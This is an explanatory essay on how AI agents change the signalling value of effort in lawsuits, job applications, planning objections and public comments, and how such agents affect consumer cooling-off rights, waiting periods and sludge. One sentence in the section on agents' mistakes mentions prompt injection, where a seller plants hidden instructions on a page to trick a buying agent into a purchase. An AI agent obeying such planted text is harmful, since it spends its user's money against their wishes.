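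### What else could explain the American rise?

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy go further than their data allow. It says that filings were already recovering in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that rising household debt pushes people who can't afford a lawyer into court. It also notes that in 2025 the Trump administration dropped or rolled back 42 consumer-protection cases and the Justice Department's civil rights division lost 70% of its lawyers. People who might once have relied on the government to sue on their behalf may have had to file their own suits.

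The debt explanation doesn't fit well, because people who fall behind on their bills mostly get sued, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. The retreat of federal enforcement is a more plausible alternative, because it would produce new plaintiffs in the areas that grew, such as civil rights and consumer credit. It could explain part of the large jump in 2025, but not why the share had already reached 14.5% by September 2024, four months before the administration took office.

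The response also criticises AI detectors, which can wrongly flag people writing in a second language and miss AI text that somebody has reworded. It wrongly says that all 1,600 sampled complaints came from self-represented people, and it treats them as the core of a paper that mainly uses court records. Its doubt about using a general-purpose detector on legal documents is fair, but the detector flagged only one in 800 complaints from before 2023, which is a good sign that false alarms are rare. If it missed some AI text, the true share would be higher.

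Stanford researchers have since adapted AI detectors to legal writing. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that the researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the civil suits, excluding debt collection, filed in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties in 2026. State courts like these handle nearly all American cases. People who would have sued anyway now use AI too, so the finding doesn't prove that AI caused the suits.

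Georgetown Law's strongest point may be its challenge to the word "burden". In Shah and Levy's own figures for cases that ended within 180 days, the share that self-represented people settled rose from about 20% to 23%, and the share they lost in a judgment fell from 19% to 13%. The share that judges dismissed rose slightly, from 60% to 63%. One would not expect these results if the courts were filling up with meritless cases.

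### Valid claims at last, or just more claims?

A hopeful interpretation is that people with good claims are finally making them, and the German jobcentre figures support it. In 2025, about a third of completed suits and between a quarter and a third of objections led to at least a partial correction. Sell adds that about half of the successful objections were due to the administration's own errors or omissions. There must have been many people who never objected to a wrong decision and would have won if they had.

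The gloomier reading is that people are filing more claims without getting better results. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI had improved claimants' chances in the German social courts. In Saxony, claimants won 21.2% of the suits that judges decided in 2025, down from 23.4% in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen. Its *Steigende Verfahrenszahlen an den Gerichten der Sächsischen Sozialgerichtsbarkeit* reports that new cases rose by 8.2% in 2025.

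The Saxon figures do not establish that weaker claims pulled down the average success rate, although they resemble the council tax example, in which weaker claims did. The success rate had already been falling, from 26.3% in 2022. Suits can take more than a year, so many of the decisions in 2025 concerned cases from before the increase. The rate also excludes 1,403 suits in which the authority gave in and the 5,643 that claimants withdrew.

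Federal court data provide the best, though incomplete, evidence of what the extra claims achieve. Each quarter, there are about 500 more early settlements and about 1,300 more early dismissals than before AI, or two to three additional dismissals for each additional settlement. More self-represented people are therefore getting something out of the courts, mainly because more of them are suing and not because AI has made them much better at winning.

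Even case outcomes don't establish how many of the new claims are valid. A defendant may settle an invalid claim because paying is cheaper than contesting it, and a judge may dismiss a valid one because the plaintiff explained it badly or chose the wrong court.

A better test would be an experiment in which a benefits office offers a free AI agent to a random half of the people it turns down, then counts how many in each half end up with a corrected decision. The count has to include everyone turned down, not only those who appeal, because the success rate per appeal can fall while more people receive what they are owed. If the group with agents files twice as many appeals but gets hardly any more corrections, the extra appeals are mostly not correcting errors.

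Knowing why claims fail would also be useful. A claim that missed a deadline or went to the wrong court might have succeeded with better help, but no agent can make a claim succeed if the claimant was never entitled to the money. Experienced judges could assess the facts of cases from before and after AI without seeing how well each case was written up.

Bad claims also burden other people, because a court has to read a claim before it can reject it. NRV (2026), a German judges' association, points out that judges must examine AI-written arguments as carefully as any others, and warns that claimants may wait longer as a result. Waits in Duisburg had not grown by the end of 2025. The average suit took 13.7 months, about a month less than the year before, although the court finished fewer cases than it received and its backlog grew by 4.4%.

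## Effort as a sign of merit or sincerity

A judge has to examine every claim, however little effort went into writing it, but an employer with sixty applications for one job can start with the people who seem to have taken some trouble. An applicant who has read the advertisement closely and answered each point in it probably wants the job and may well be good at it. The letter is useful to the employer only because weaker or less interested applicants would not have bothered to write it.

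A letter like this is a costly signal, meaning an act that is informative because it is harder, or less worthwhile, for people who lack the quality it indicates. The economist Michael Spence developed the theory in 1973. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) restates his condition that a signal, however hard to produce, sorts people by ability only if producing more of it is less of a burden for abler people. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast interview with the economist Bo Cowgill, Benzell and Fradkin give the example of a tribe that admits anyone who kills a lion. The hunt is useful to the tribe because tough people find it easier than others do, not because the tribe needs dead lions. Once everybody has a gun, killing a lion no longer shows who is tough.

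### Two applicants and a letter

Suppose a job is worth $100 to each of two applicants, and the employer will hire anyone who sends four paragraphs about it. Writing a paragraph takes $10 worth of effort for the abler applicant and $30 worth for the other. The abler applicant applies because the four paragraphs take only $40 worth of effort, while the other stays away because they would take $120 worth. The employer has then found the better worker without testing anybody.

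Now AI cuts the cost of a paragraph to $4 for the abler applicant and $5 for the other. Four paragraphs cost them $16 and $20, so both apply and the letter no longer distinguishes them. The employer could distinguish them again by requiring 21 paragraphs, which would cost the abler applicant $84 and the other $105. The abler applicant would then spend more than twice as much as before AI, even though each paragraph is cheaper. If a paragraph cost both applicants $1, no length would distinguish them.

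AI can also help the abler applicant more than the weaker one. Suppose the employer asks instead for a working prototype, which would take $150 of effort from the abler applicant and $200 from the weaker one, so neither makes one. With AI, the abler applicant, who knows what to ask for and notices mistakes, needs only $50 of effort, while the weaker applicant still needs $120. Now only the abler applicant builds a prototype, so the employer can use it to tell the two apart, which was not possible before.

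A letter can also show interest, even if it takes everyone the same effort to write. Only people with enough to gain take the trouble, as with Nichols and Zeckhauser's ordeals. Fradkin thinks cover letters mostly show this kind of effort rather than skill. Cowgill replies that a less famous university may badly want to know whether a candidate would come. Once a letter takes almost no effort, people with little interest write too. AI gives abler people better letters, but these don't show the employer who is interested.

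### What tailoring was worth on Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, workers from around the world apply by sending employers a price and a brief written proposal. In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, the economist Anaïs Galdin says employers get about 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable.

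Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs there between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score a large sample of the proposals from 0 to 2 on each of nine questions. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the job post and understood its goal, and counted double. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, grammar and tone. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got no marks for tailoring. On a small subset, the model's marks agreed with a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' marks agreed with each other.

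Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring raised a worker's chance of being hired by the same amount as a $25.67 price cut, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. There was no evidence in the data that employers would also pay more for good grammar or a professional tone.

The tailoring seems to have worked as Spence's theory predicts. Galdin and Silbert measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application, which averaged about a minute and a half. The same worker wrote a more tailored proposal when they spent longer, and workers who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. So even a very small amount of effort gave employers useful information.

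By spring 2024, the value of the same improvement in a proposal had fallen to $14.85. Proposal scores varied more than before, but a high score no longer predicted a well-finished job. Among proposals from the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Employers put more weight on reputation instead, and the value of a comparable improvement in reputation rose from about $28 to $46.

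To estimate how this affects hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and removed the written signal. The most able fifth of workers then won 19% fewer jobs, and the least able fifth won 14% more. More able workers tend to need higher pay, so they lose out when employers have little but price to compare. Wages fell by 5%, which roughly offset the loss from hiring weaker workers. Employers as a group therefore lost almost nothing in the simulation, so they have less reason than able workers to repair the signal.

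The real market has not changed as much as the simulated one. Tailoring kept more than half its value, and the share of jobs that workers completed was 99% of its earlier level. AI may have helped weaker workers finish their coding, which would hide some of the damage. Still, the simulation is better read as an estimate of the effect of losing the signal altogether than as a measurement of what has happened.

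### One button for a tailored letter

Freelancer.com introduced its letter-writing tool without warning on 19 April 2023, and only workers on certain paid plans could use it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compares workers with and without access, using 5.8 million applications for programming and internet marketing jobs. It measures tailoring more simply, by how closely the distinctive words in a letter match those in the job post.

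Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and the workers who had previously written the most generic letters gained most from access to it. Access also seemed to raise a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5%, but this result did not hold under stricter checks.

Across the market, the link between tailoring a letter and hearing back from the employer weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for other letters. Some of the workers who didn't use the tool were probably using ChatGPT, whose much-improved GPT-4 model had come out a month earlier. Employers could not see which workers had used AI, so anyone who still wrote a careful letter by hand was likely to get less credit for it. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted the letters more than newcomers did.

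Employers gave reputation 22% more weight than before when deciding whom to contact. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, pay or completed jobs over the following five months. Work could still have moved from one group of people to another, and a shift towards reputation is bad for anyone looking for a first job.

Most workers sent the tool's letters with few or no changes. When a worker spent longer than usual editing a letter, the chance of an offer was higher by about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted letters. Editing may have improved the letters, or workers may have edited most carefully when the job suited them.

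### Recruiters who could not tell

In a Dutch experiment reported in *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues recruited 137 students in spring 2024 to write to Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo about an entry-level job. They randomly chose which students could use ChatGPT. Two recruiters from each company, who did not know about the two groups, marked the letters and rated how likely they would be to invite each writer to an interview.

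Students with ChatGPT wrote letters that were better by more than 0.2 standard deviations, and weaker applicants improved most, but the students' chances of an interview did not rise. Recruiters cared mainly about applicants' motivation and the letter's clarity. ChatGPT improved openings and conclusions but not the passages on motivation, even though students repeatedly asked it to improve them. It cut grammatical mistakes by 39% but added longer words, so the letters were no clearer overall.

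These students used GPT-3.5, which is very weak by the standards of late 2026, so newer models may not share its failure with motivation. If a newer model can convincingly explain why someone wants to work at a bank, the part of the letter that recruiters trusted most becomes as easy to produce as the rest.

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters judged some of the same letters and were no better than chance at guessing which students had used ChatGPT. When told who had, they gave more credit to excellent letters written without it. A good writer therefore benefits from being able to prove that they wrote without help, but an ordinary letter cannot prove this.

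### Who gains most from AI

The evidence so far suggests that AI mostly helps weaker writers catch up. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the paper behind the podcast, argue that this may not hold everywhere. In their model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the writer's effort, expertise and luck, plus a boost from AI where it is available. The boost differs from person to person, and AI's effect on the gap between experts and weaker writers depends on whether experts get the larger boosts.

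It is not enough for experts to gain slightly more. Differences in the boost make pitches vary for reasons that have nothing to do with expertise, and this confuses the reader unless the link is fairly strong. Suppose expertise, luck and the boost all vary equally widely, and let r be the correlation between expertise and the boost. Without AI, the pitch accounts for half of the variation in expertise. With AI, it accounts for

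(1 + r)² ÷ (3 + 2r).

If the boost is unrelated to expertise, that is a third. A correlation of 0.2 between the two raises it to 42%, which is still worse than no AI, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 56%, which is better. The break-even correlation is about 0.37.

Cowgill and colleagues asked job candidates and entrepreneurs to write pitches with and without ChatGPT, and had employers and investors guess the writers' expertise. The guesses were 4 to 9% further from the truth when the writers used ChatGPT. Weaker candidates seemed to get slightly larger boosts, though the evidence is thin. Evaluators also became more interested in more expensive information, such as background checks.

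Among writers from countries where English is not the main language, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and guesses about their expertise became more accurate. Perhaps their English had made it harder to see what they knew. An employer who bans AI in applications may therefore learn less about these applicants, though more about others.

Cowgill also suggests that many tests have too low a ceiling. A good cover letter has little room to get better, so AI mainly improves the bad ones. Fradkin's example of a test with a high ceiling is a take-home data analysis, where an expert with AI can do much better than a beginner with the same tools.

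### If polish is for sale

Two theoretical papers from late 2026 consider what employers and AI companies would do next. In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) study an employer who can see applicants' work history but has to rely on written reports for their other qualities. Applicants can exaggerate in these reports, and some are much better at it than others. If everyone exaggerated equally, the employer could correct for it. But when skill at exaggerating varies widely, an impressive report mostly shows that the applicant is good at exaggerating. Qian and Yu prove that as this variation grows, the socially best rule approaches ignoring the reports and hiring on work history alone.

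Qian and Yu assume that, among people with the same record, skill at polishing is unrelated to hidden ability. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with the Dutch result, in which weaker applicants gained most. Employers on Freelancer.com would also lose considerably by hiring on the record alone. Galdin and Silbert estimate that what employers can see about a worker, such as reputation, explains only about 3% of the differences in ability, and more than four in five of those who applied after ChatGPT's release had never won a job on the site.

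Qian and Yu propose two routes. The employer hires people with strong records without asking them to write anything, and lets some of the others earn a place through a demanding report. Under further assumptions, this scheme captures nearly all the benefit that reports can still provide. It also spares most applicants the writing. Employers don't do the writing themselves, so they may go on requiring letters that no longer affect who gets hired, in which case the applicants' effort is wasted.

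In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) also considers the companies that sell the help. One of the paper's main results is that when imitation gets easier, able people may have to produce so much more to stand out that they end up worse off, even if employers still identify them correctly. The 21-paragraph letter is a simple case of this. An AI company has a reason to improve its tool for weaker applicants, because abler ones then have to buy more help to stay ahead.

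In Vaccari's model, competition between companies selling the same finished tool pushes its price down to the cost of running it, and applicants' letters again indicate their ability. A single seller may prefer a market in which strong and weak applicants send the same letter. Evidence that is harder to replace with AI, such as a supervised work trial, makes imitation more difficult, but it can backfire if the seller changes which customers it serves in response. Nobody has tested these predictions on real AI prices.

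Whether writing remains a useful signal also depends on what people learn from AI. *Performance Manipulation* concludes that AI would permanently end the sorting only if its abilities grew faster than the human skills it helps to develop. This is easy to imagine, given how fast AI has improved.

### Planning objections and public comments

Officials have also used effort as a guide to how much people care. A planning objection once showed a council that somebody minded enough about a building to write. Volunteers who rely on strangers' contributions have used effort in the same way. The maintainers of Matplotlib, a widely used free software library, reject code changes from AI agents, partly because agents can propose changes with little effort while a few people still have to review each one by hand. A commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes both cases as systems that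 treated volume as a sign of human effort.

In the English county of Kent, Hannah and Paul George put hundreds of hours into opposing plans to convert a building near their home. They concluded that objecting was practically impossible without expensive legal help, so they built Objector, an AI tool that compares a planning application with the relevant policies and writes a formal objection in minutes.

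The Georges plainly cared about the building, but the procedure was nearly too hard for them. Whether someone managed to object depended on legal knowledge and spare time as well as concern. By Spence's standard, the effort of objecting was a poor signal of concern, because it could be far greater for a worried neighbour without legal training than for a mildly annoyed solicitor.

Objector still changes what the number of letters means. Suppose 1,000 people live near a site, and 300 of them would rather it stayed as it is. Writing an objection is as bad as losing $60, and only 20 of them mind the proposed building enough to do it, so the council gets 20 letters. If a tool makes writing only as bad as losing $2, perhaps 250 people write, though nobody's opinion has changed. The council now has a better count of the opponents, but the letters no longer pick out those who mind most. A councillor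 who compares the 250 letters with the 20 about a similar building last year would wrongly think that this one is far more unpopular.

The letters' reasons don't lose their value in the same way. If a conversion does break a parking policy, an objection on that ground is equally valid whether a neighbour or a language model found the policy. But somebody has to check the claim, and O'Reilly reports that planners must read every comment and that councils are preparing for thousands of complex ones per consultation.

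In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in part of Southern California, voted seven to five against phasing out gas-powered appliances after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing the rule. According to O'Reilly, the emails came through CiviClick, an AI-powered campaigning platform. When the agency's cybersecurity staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, residents said they did not know anyone was using their names.

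The check shows that some of the emails were false, but not how many, because O'Reilly doesn't report how many people the staff reached. It also doesn't prove that the emails decided the vote, since other board members may have opposed the rule for their own reasons. But if officials read the 20,000 emails as coming from 20,000 people who had each taken some trouble, they were misled about the number of people as well as the amount of trouble.

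A letter written with Objector expresses a view its sender holds and wants the council to hear. The tool supplies legal knowledge and wording, as a solicitor would. When a campaign sends an email in the name of someone who never agreed to it, the campaign also supplies the opinion and the supposed sender. O'Reilly calls the first amplification and the second fabrication. The effort of writing used to limit both. At five minutes each, 20,000 separate emails would take one person about 1,700 hours to write. A campaign could always send the same letter 20,000 times, but officials can easily spot identical copies, and a language model can word each one differently.

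It is sometimes unclear whether a comment reflects its sender's own view. A supporter may let a campaign send comments without reading them, or ask a chatbot whether to worry about a development and adopt whatever it suggests. A reasonable test is whether the person knew about the letter, agreed to its being sent and would stand by its main point if an official phoned. Someone who has never heard of the proposed rule fails this test, but a supporter who passes it holds the view even if software generated the arguments.

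Officials need different information when comments are genuine but numerous than when they are false. For genuine comments, O'Reilly points to Consult, a British government tool that sorts responses by theme, which the Scottish government tried on a consultation about cosmetic procedures. For false ones, it recommends checking that each comment comes from a real person, as a bill that the US House of Representatives passed in 2024 would require. It links the Californian case to the lack of such a duty in federal law, but the bill's rules for federal agencies would not have covered the South Coast district, which is not one. Proof that the commenters existed would not have been enough there anyway, because the residents were real. The agency discovered the problem only by asking them whether they had written.

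## Cooling-off and waiting periods

Some rules demand little effort but require a wait, such as fourteen days, between a person's first decision and when it becomes final. An AI agent can write a planning objection in minutes, but it can't shorten this wait. Nor can it save its user hours, as it could by standing in a queue, because people get on with their lives during the fourteen days.

The law gives people time in two ways. A cooling-off period lets them agree now and withdraw later, while a waiting period delays the act itself.

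People in the European Union who buy online can usually withdraw from the purchase within 14 days "for any reason without justification", according to the consumer organisation BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The period starts on delivery for goods and on the day of the contract for services. The same right covers sales at the door. The 2011 Consumer Rights Directive gives online buyers this right because they haven't seen the goods. It gives doorstep buyers the right because they may have agreed under pressure, and only this second reason concerns cooling off.

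The American equivalent, the Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule, is narrower. It gives buyers three business days to cancel many sales made in their homes or at temporary venues such as fairgrounds, but it doesn't cover purchases made entirely online, by post or by phone.

Handgun laws are the best-known example of a mandatory waiting period. In January 2024, six states and the District of Columbia required a wait for all gun purchases, and four more states required one for certain types of gun, according to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*. The waits ranged from 3 to 14 days.

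The two forms have different outcomes for buyers who do nothing. A buyer who loses interest in a handgun during the waiting period never collects it, but one who loses interest in a vacuum cleaner bought at the door still owns it unless they cancel the sale.

### Why a delay might change a decision

In 1996 the economist George Loewenstein set out the psychological theory that anger, fear or excitement can push people into acts they later regret, and that these states soon pass. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) builds on this work and cites Card and Dahl's finding that domestic violence rises by 10% after the local American football team unexpectedly loses.

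Suppose a blender costs $100 and is worth $70 to someone in a calm mood. During a sales demonstration it seems worth $60 more, and this extra halves every day. After t days the blender seems worth

70 + 60 × (1/2)^t dollars.

An impulsive shopper might value a blender at $130 on the spot, $100 after one day and $85 after two. A wait of more than a day prevents the purchase because the blender is by then worth less to the shopper than its price. Somebody who calmly values it at $120 still buys it after the wait and loses only a few days' use.

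Losing a few days' use of a handgun isn't always a small loss, because a person who wants one because someone is threatening them may need it most during the wait. Luca and colleagues stress that a waiting period doesn't restrict who may own a gun, which is true but doesn't answer this objection.

### Evidence from handgun sales

Luca and colleagues recorded every change in state waiting periods between 1970 and 2014. They compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change in other states, adjusting for poverty, alcohol consumption, age and other differences.

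However, states choose their own laws, and a state that adopts a wait may be changing in other ways too. The researchers therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that forced 19 states to introduce a five-day wait in February 1994. An instant check replaced the federal waiting requirement in November 1998. The Act also required background checks, which might have reduced deaths without any wait. Some states met this requirement with instant checks and no wait, which helps to separate the two effects.

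| Estimated effect of a waiting period | Gun homicides | Gun suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues, all changes 1970–2014 | 17% fewer | 7–11% fewer |
| Luca and colleagues, Brady Act, 1990–1998 | 17% fewer | 6% fewer |
| *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) | 1% fewer | 2% fewer |

In an average state, a 17% drop is about 36 fewer gun homicides a year. Killings by other means did not rise noticeably, so would-be killers don't seem to have switched weapons. The suicide result is less certain because it didn't hold when the researchers allowed each state to follow its own long-term trend, and some versions of the analysis suggested that people partly switched to other methods.

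The 2024 study seriously challenges the homicide result. It estimated the effects of six kinds of gun law together, from the fifth year after each law took effect. Its 95% range for homicides runs from a 13% fall to a 14% rise, which excludes a 17% fall. But it estimates an 86% probability that waits reduce gun deaths overall. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since the federal wait lasted less than five years.

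Reviewers of the wider literature are more confident that waiting periods reduce suicide than that they reduce homicide. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, which examines Wisconsin's 2015 repeal of its 48-hour wait, cites a review that found "moderate evidence" of fewer gun suicides. *Trends and Disparities* describes the evidence on homicide as limited, and adds that waits of two to seven days seem to work best. If so, a short pause provides most of the benefit, as one would expect if the dangerous mood passes quickly.

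Waiting periods probably prevent some deaths, but the 17% figure for homicides looks optimistic. It is also unclear how far this evidence applies to shopping, where the stakes are lower and the buyer usually has to act to undo the decision.

### How often buyers change their minds

Buyers seem to rarely use cooling-off rights. The law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed American businesses that have to offer them, and reported in 2014 that few customers cancelled. Online shoppers return plenty of clothes, but often because the clothes don't fit, which has more to do with buying them unseen than with cooling off.

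Few cancellations could mean that few people regret their purchases, or that many do but find cancelling too much trouble. The buyer who values the blender at $70 would gain $30 by returning it for their $100. But if posting it and chasing the refund is as bad as losing $35, they keep a blender they wish they hadn't bought, even though the wait gave them time to calm down and change their mind.

The EU has tried to remove some of this hassle. Since 19 June 2026, websites and apps that sell to consumers must also let them withdraw from the contract there, according to ECC-Net's *New law makes it easier to cancel online purchases* (2026). Consumers submit a withdrawal and then confirm it, and Heywood, in *EU withdrawal buttons required for consumer online contracts from June 19 2026*, says the aim is to make leaving a contract as easy as entering one. De Smedt, in *New EU rules on withdrawing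 from online contracts*, says the function must be prominent and easy to find. It isn't required for contracts made in person, by email or by phone, or for perishable or made-to-order goods, according to an Irish law firm's summary on Mondaq.

The withdrawal button may help show why people rarely withdraw. If withdrawals rise sharply for purchases where fit doesn't matter, hassle was probably holding people back.

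### An agent that reminds, and one that finishes the job

An agent can reduce the hassle further. It can note the deadline, ask its user on the twelfth day whether they still want the blender, and complete the withdrawal form. Somebody still has to pack the parcel, but if the remaining trouble is equivalent to $5, returning the blender is clearly worthwhile. Using an agent this way serves the purpose of the cooling-off period better than the law does alone, because the buyer has just as long to think and less work to do.

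A merchant has less reason to have its agent send such a reminder. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by the law professor Christoph Busch for the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that a merchant's agent may steer buyers towards the merchant's products without their noticing.

The same ability to track a deadline can defeat a compulsory wait. Suppose a betting site makes customers wait a day before they can raise their spending limit, then asks them to confirm the change. After a night of losses, 100 customers ask for a higher limit. By the next evening, 40 no longer want one. If customers have to confirm for themselves, those 40 do nothing and their limits stay the same.

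Now suppose all 100 told their agents to confirm as soon as the day ended. Perhaps ten of the 40 remember to cancel the instruction. The other 30 get a higher limit they no longer want, although every customer waited the full day. In effect, the agent has turned a waiting period into a cooling-off period, because the change now goes through unless the customer stops it.

Even then, the wait still has some use, because nobody can bet the extra money on the bad night itself. Luca and colleagues suggest that a handgun waiting period might work in several ways: the buyer's mood may pass, the opportunity for violence may close, and people with a short-lived bad motive may not bother to start. If the purchase were scheduled in advance, the opportunity could still close during the wait, but a buyer who had calmed down would no longer have to decide again.

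For handguns, this is mostly hypothetical because buyers generally have to collect the gun in person. Gun law is also unusually strict about people buying guns on someone else's behalf. According to *Trends and Disparities*, one purpose of the wait is to give police time to check for "straw" purchasers, who can legally buy a gun but are buying it for someone who can't. Rules that let people complete the last step online lack this protection.

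### Purchases without a moment of decision

Some agents will buy things when no one is making a decision to buy. In January, a runner might tell an agent to order a certain pair of shoes once the price drops below €80, and the shoes arrive in April.

The runner chose the price calmly and never saw the shop's countdown clock, so they have less need to cool off than an ordinary shopper. But nobody has looked at the shoes, so the right to inspect and return them matters more. That right still works well here because the fourteen days start on delivery, and the runner is likely to notice when the parcel arrives.

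Services are more of a problem. CERRE gives the example of an agent that switches its user's energy supplier. The fourteen days start when the agent makes the contract, so they may be over before the user sees a bill. Unless the agent promptly reports what it has done, the user gets no time to reconsider, which is the purpose of the right.

CERRE's other example is booking a flight, for which EU law gives no right of withdrawal, so any second thoughts have to come before the booking. Buyers of downloads lose the right if they agree to immediate delivery and acknowledge that they will lose it. An agent that ticks every box needed to complete an order could waive the right without its user knowing.

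Where the right applies, it also protects the buyer against an agent's mistakes. A seller might plant hidden instructions on a page to trick an agent into buying, an attack known as prompt injection. CERRE points out that EU law protects people from manipulative design but doesn't give their agents equivalent protection, and that it is unclear who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. A buyer who withdraws in time doesn't have to settle that question, because they don't have to give a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage.

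### Ordering five and keeping one

An agent can also use the right to withdraw routinely, for example by ordering five jackets so that its user can keep one and return the rest. Many people already do this. It doesn't interfere with cooling off, and trying on a jacket bought unseen is close to what the right is for. But shops have depended on most customers not bothering to do this.

Suppose a customer ordering a jacket considers adding a second and returning whichever one they like less. There is a 20% chance that the second will be worth €40 more to them, so adding it is worth €8 on average. If returning a jacket is as much trouble as losing €12, the customer orders only one. If an agent fills in the form and books the courier, reducing the trouble to €3, the customer orders both. The customer is then €5 better off on average, and the shop spends €10 handling the return.

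Shops will recover the money, probably through higher prices for everyone, including customers who never return anything. But EU law lets them charge for return postage, and in this example a €6 charge would be enough to put the customer off the second jacket. Buyers must also pay for any loss of value if they do more with an item than they could have done in a shop, so an agent can't use the right to cancel to get them a free jacket for a wedding.

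### What regulators have said about agents that buy

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began with agents that work for sellers. In March 2026, its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* told businesses that they are as responsible for an agent as for an employee. An agent that handles refunds must respect the buyer's right to change their mind, and one that answers queries must not make that right difficult to use. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

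The CMA has also considered agents that act for buyers. The law firm Ashurst describes an example from a CMA policy paper, in which a personal agent watches prices, switches providers and makes purchases. The paper describes benefits, such as saved time and less mental effort, as well as risks. Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law* says these risks could lead to breaches of cancellation rights. It also reports that the CMA starts from the position that consumer law applies whether or not a human makes the decision.

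The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* reports that the CMA and three other British regulators issued a joint statement in October 2026 on how existing law applies to personal agents. The same group, the DRCF, had published *The Future of Agentic AI* in March 2026, but that was a discussion paper and not official policy.

EU law is less settled. CERRE argues that the law assumes a human is making the purchase, often while looking at a screen. Agents increasingly deal with a shop's computers directly, so their users may never see the new withdrawal button or the page that tells them about their right to withdraw. They still have the right if they don't see the button, but they can't use it if they don't know about it.

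On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that includes rules on agents that act on people's behalf (Domínguez de Olazábal, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026). The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) comes with a second proposal that would amend the Consumer Rights Directive to reduce paperwork for traders. Neither is law yet. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the Act would not apply until a year after it comes into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

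Regulators in the United States have less to clarify, because federal law gives no general right to withdraw from an online purchase. If an agent buys something its user doesn't want, the user mostly depends on the shop's returns policy.

### Is a confirmation a pause?

EU law requires online buyers to acknowledge explicitly that their order obliges them to pay, typically by clicking a clearly labelled button. CERRE considers it unresolved whether an agent can do this for its user. The button is mainly meant to prevent hidden charges, but it also gives buyers a last moment to think, which they lose if an agent clicks it for them.

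An agent could ask its user before it buys anything, but a user who approves forty purchases a month, nearly all of them groceries, will soon tap "yes" without reading. Domínguez de Olazábal describes how companies turned cookie consent into an obstacle course, and fears that more settings and repeated choices will frustrate people in the same way. CERRE wants the rules to distinguish agents that check every step from those that act alone, and to be stricter where the risk is greater. An agent might then buy milk without asking, but ask before buying a €600 sofa or a flight that its user can't cancel.

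Asking people again can also wear them down. The proposed Act would ban repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, as well as deliberately making it complicated to refuse. The new withdrawal function requires a single confirmation, which guards against a mistaken click, but a fourth request to reconsider mainly helps the seller.

The timing of a confirmation request matters as much as its frequency. A buyer asked ten seconds after the blender demonstration still thinks the machine is worth almost $130 and will say yes, but two days later the same buyer thinks it is worth $85 and will say no. An agent could easily hold the order for two days before asking, if the seller keeps the price open. A "today only" discount would defeat this, since the buyer would have to decide while still excited or pay more for waiting.

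## Hassle that benefits the seller

A shop can profit from hasty decisions by ending its discount at midnight, but sellers can also profit when customers never get round to deciding. A gym may let people join online in two minutes but deliberately make anyone who wants to leave phone during office hours, wait a long time on hold, refuse three special offers and send a signed letter.

Sludge is friction that benefits the organisation imposing it at the expense of the person who faces it. Because sludge exists, friction doesn't deserve protection merely because somebody intended it. The gym's difficult cancellation process and a handgun waiting period are both intentional, but the waiting period is meant to protect the buyer and the people around them, while the cancellation process takes money from members who have already decided to leave.

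One useful test is whether the friction would still work if the organisation openly explained it. A five-day wait meant to calm buyers down works just as well when the state announces its purpose, but a gym that advertised how hard it was to leave would sign up fewer members.

### How sellers profit when people give up

When a subscription renews automatically, the seller treats the customer's silence as permission to charge. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) gives the seller's reason, which is that subscribers who had to reconfirm every month would sometimes forget or reconsider. Free trials that turn into paid subscriptions cause the most complaints. In January 2026 the FTC alleged that the website JustAnswer advertised access for $1 to $5 and then charged up to $125 a month. Few people want to reorder their bottled water every month, so automatic renewal is sludge only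 when the seller hides the terms or makes stopping difficult.

Sellers profit when customers don't collect the rebates and refunds they are owed. A customer who is owed $30 and expects to spend an hour on the phone to get it may sensibly decide not to claim it, and the company keeps the money.

Discounts for people who search are a less clear case, because the hassle can help some buyers. Suppose an item costs a shop $50. Fifty customers would pay $100 for it, and another fifty would pay only $70 but would spend an evening looking for a coupon. If the shop offers a $30 coupon that only the second group will bother to find, it sells to both groups and makes a profit of $3,500. If agents find the coupon for everybody, all the customers pay $70 and the profit falls to $2,000. The shop would make $2,500 by selling only to the first group at $100, so it drops the coupon, and the second group no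 longer buys the item.

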